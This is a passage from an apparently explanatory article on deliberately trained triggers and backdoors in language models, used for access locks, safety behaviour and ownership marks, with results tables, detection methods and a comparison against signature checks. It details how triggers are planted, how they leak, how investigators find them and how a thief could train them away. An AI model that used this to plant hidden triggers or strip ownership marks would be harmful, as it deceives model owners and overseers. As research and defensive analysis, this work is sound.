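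The training data give the model two answers to each question and mark one as preferred. For a medical question with the key, the preferred answer is a detailed one. Without the key it is a refusal. Let

r(y) = β ln(f(y) / f_ref(y)),

where f(y) is the probability that the model gives answer y, f_ref(y) is the same probability before this training, and β is a constant. The loss for each pair is

−ln s(r(preferred) − r(rejected)),

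where s is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. The total adds a part for restricted questions and a part for public ones. As printed, the formula has no term for a restricted question without the key, but the model could not learn to refuse without such examples, and the description of the training data includes them.

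Three Llama models chose correctly between answering and refusing in at least 99.7% of the medical tests. In a second test, the restricted subject was a group of invented authors, and the models chose correctly 94.75% to 98.13% of the time, but a model that answered everything would have scored 90.91%. General ability changed little. In the medical version, the largest drop on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was from 65.2% to 63.9%.

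To test whether someone could guess the key, Liu and colleagues tried ten random wrong keys at each of three lengths, and every model refused every time. This doesn't establish their conclusion that only an exact match unlocks the model, because random keys would almost never share even one token with the real key in the right place. SEW's results suggest a harder test, using keys with eight or nine of the ten tokens right. Liu and colleagues also did not test whether someone with the weights could train the refusals away.

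All authorized users of the model share one fixed key. If one of them leaks it, the owner has to retrain the model to replace the key, and until then anyone who has the key can use the model. Liu and colleagues list the fixed key as a limitation of their work and call for strict key management.

### Four uses in four language models

*Backdoor4Good* tests several protective triggers with the same method. Each is a marker that the owner places in the system prompt, where users don't normally see it:

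- **Safety:** the model refuses harmful requests.
- **Style:** it opens its answer with a fixed friendly phrase.
- **Access:** it gives medical answers instead of a disclaimer.
- **Identity:** it names the team that configured it.

Li and colleagues trained a small set of extra weights for each behavior, using 200 ordinary examples and 200 with the marker. This took about two to four minutes. Each cell in the table shows how often the behavior appeared with the marker, then without it.

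| Model | Safety | Style | Access | Identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% / 0% | 100% / 4% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100% / 0% | 94% / 2% | 82% / 0% | 100% / 0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% / 2% | 100% / 2% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% |

Activation averages 98.5% across the table, and leakage averages 0.6%. Ten to twenty triggered examples were enough for Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, and marker length made little difference.

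The evidence that the models kept their general abilities is weaker. Every version of every model scored exactly 50% on RTE, a test with two possible answers. This is no better than guessing, so the test could not have detected any damage. On a test of telling positive reviews from negative ones, Qwen2.5 scored 86% after the safety training but only 72% after the access training.

The behaviors often survived further training on general instructions. Training on computer code weakened some of them, and in certain models the safety behavior was the most fragile. Li and colleagues found that a trigger lasts best if later training leaves the system prompt alone. These were ordinary updates, not attempts to remove the trigger, so the results are little evidence of whether it would survive a thief's attempt to remove it.

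When all four triggers were combined, they still activated almost every time in Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, but the access trigger became much less reliable in Gemma 2. An owner who wants several behaviors therefore has to test them together.

Anyone who sees a fixed text marker can reuse it. If the marker controls access, one leaked system prompt containing it is enough to open the model to everybody. Reuse is less of a problem when the marker identifies the model's owner, because the reply names the real owner no matter who sends the marker. But a suspect who has seen the marker can filter it out of future prompts, and a false claimant can train their own marker into a copy in a few minutes.

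### Can a trained trigger stay hidden?

Investigators can sometimes find signs of planted behavior without seeing the trigger in use. *Trigger in the Haystack*, a scanner from Microsoft, tries to extract training examples that a language model has memorized, then looks for strings that recur in them. The scanner's developers tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). It works mainly on fixed triggers and offers no guarantee. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that found phrases such as "you are now deployed" in a model whose real trigger was a deployment marker. None of the phrases set off the behavior, but an investigator would learn from them where to look.

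Kaneko's October 2026 theorem, explained earlier, shows that someone with the weights and as many labelled examples as the owner used can reconstruct a rule installed through labels, because installing a rule this way amounts to learning it. Keeping a key secret does not prevent this, because the key affects the training only through the labels.

Models that learn the backdoor and models trained to reconstruct its rule are about equally accurate in practice. In Kaneko's test with a single secret position, models that learned the backdoor from 10,000 triggers applied it to new inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and models trained to reconstruct the rule reached 85% to 93%. With triggers based on sentence structure, writing style or a statistical pattern of words, the average accuracy of the two groups differed by at most two percentage points.

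The theorem assumes that the investigator has labelled examples, and getting them can be the main difficulty. Kaneko tested this with backdoors that respond only when a text contains all of their secret strings. An existing search tool generated likely triggers from the model alone, and the model's responses served as the labels. For one or two strings, this worked as well as having the true labels. For three to eight, it took about three times as many examples. With ten strings, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples.

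An owner could therefore make a trigger harder to find with a more complicated rule, but the trigger probably will not stay hidden once examples circulate. Every authorized query to an access lock is an example, and the suspect in an ownership dispute receives the triggers during the test.

The theorem is less of an obstacle to using a fixed list of triggers with random labels, like the one Adi and colleagues used. A network can memorize such a list even though the labels follow no learnable rule. In Kaneko's hardest case, the models could not apply the rule to new inputs at all, yet they classified 82% to 87% of their training inputs correctly. Labels from a keyed hash are also unpredictable, so seeing some of the triggers does not reveal the labels of the rest.

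If a trained trigger works on new inputs, other people can learn its rule from enough examples. A memorized list of triggers avoids this problem, but the owner cannot add to the list after training and uses up part of it in each dispute. A signature check avoids both problems because the owner can sign new inputs indefinitely without teaching anyone else to do so.

### Trained triggers and signature checks compared

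| | Trained trigger | Signature check |
|---|---|---|
| Forgery | No proof against it; searches can find substitutes | Infeasible if the signature scheme is secure |
| Reuse after disclosure | Anyone can replay the trigger, and can copy a fixed pattern onto new inputs | Anyone can replay a signed input, but only the key holder can sign a new message |
| Further training | Weakens many marks; some recover | Does not affect the verifier |
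| Deletion | No separate part to remove, but a thief can train the behavior away | A thief can delete the verifier and keep the classifier intact |
| Ordinary accuracy | Watermarks cost from nothing to about 6 points; noise-trained ResNet-18 locks cost 16 to 38 | No loss |
| Imitation | Some marks partly survive | The mark disappears |

The entries for signature checks assume that the signature covers the whole relevant message, unlike the one in Ngo and colleagues' image attack.

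Trained triggers are most useful for tracing, because a customer who leaks a copy has the file and could remove a verifier. *Hot-Swap MarkBoard*, for example, uses them for this purpose. They are least useful for online authentication, because the server can check signatures before it runs the model. A trained lock would give every user the same reusable secret and might also lower accuracy.

An owner can use both methods on the same classifier to support an ownership claim, since attaching a verifier does not change the weights that hold a trained mark. A thief would then have to delete the verifier and train the mark away. The owner can run the signature test first and reveal the trained triggers only if the suspect's copy fails that test.
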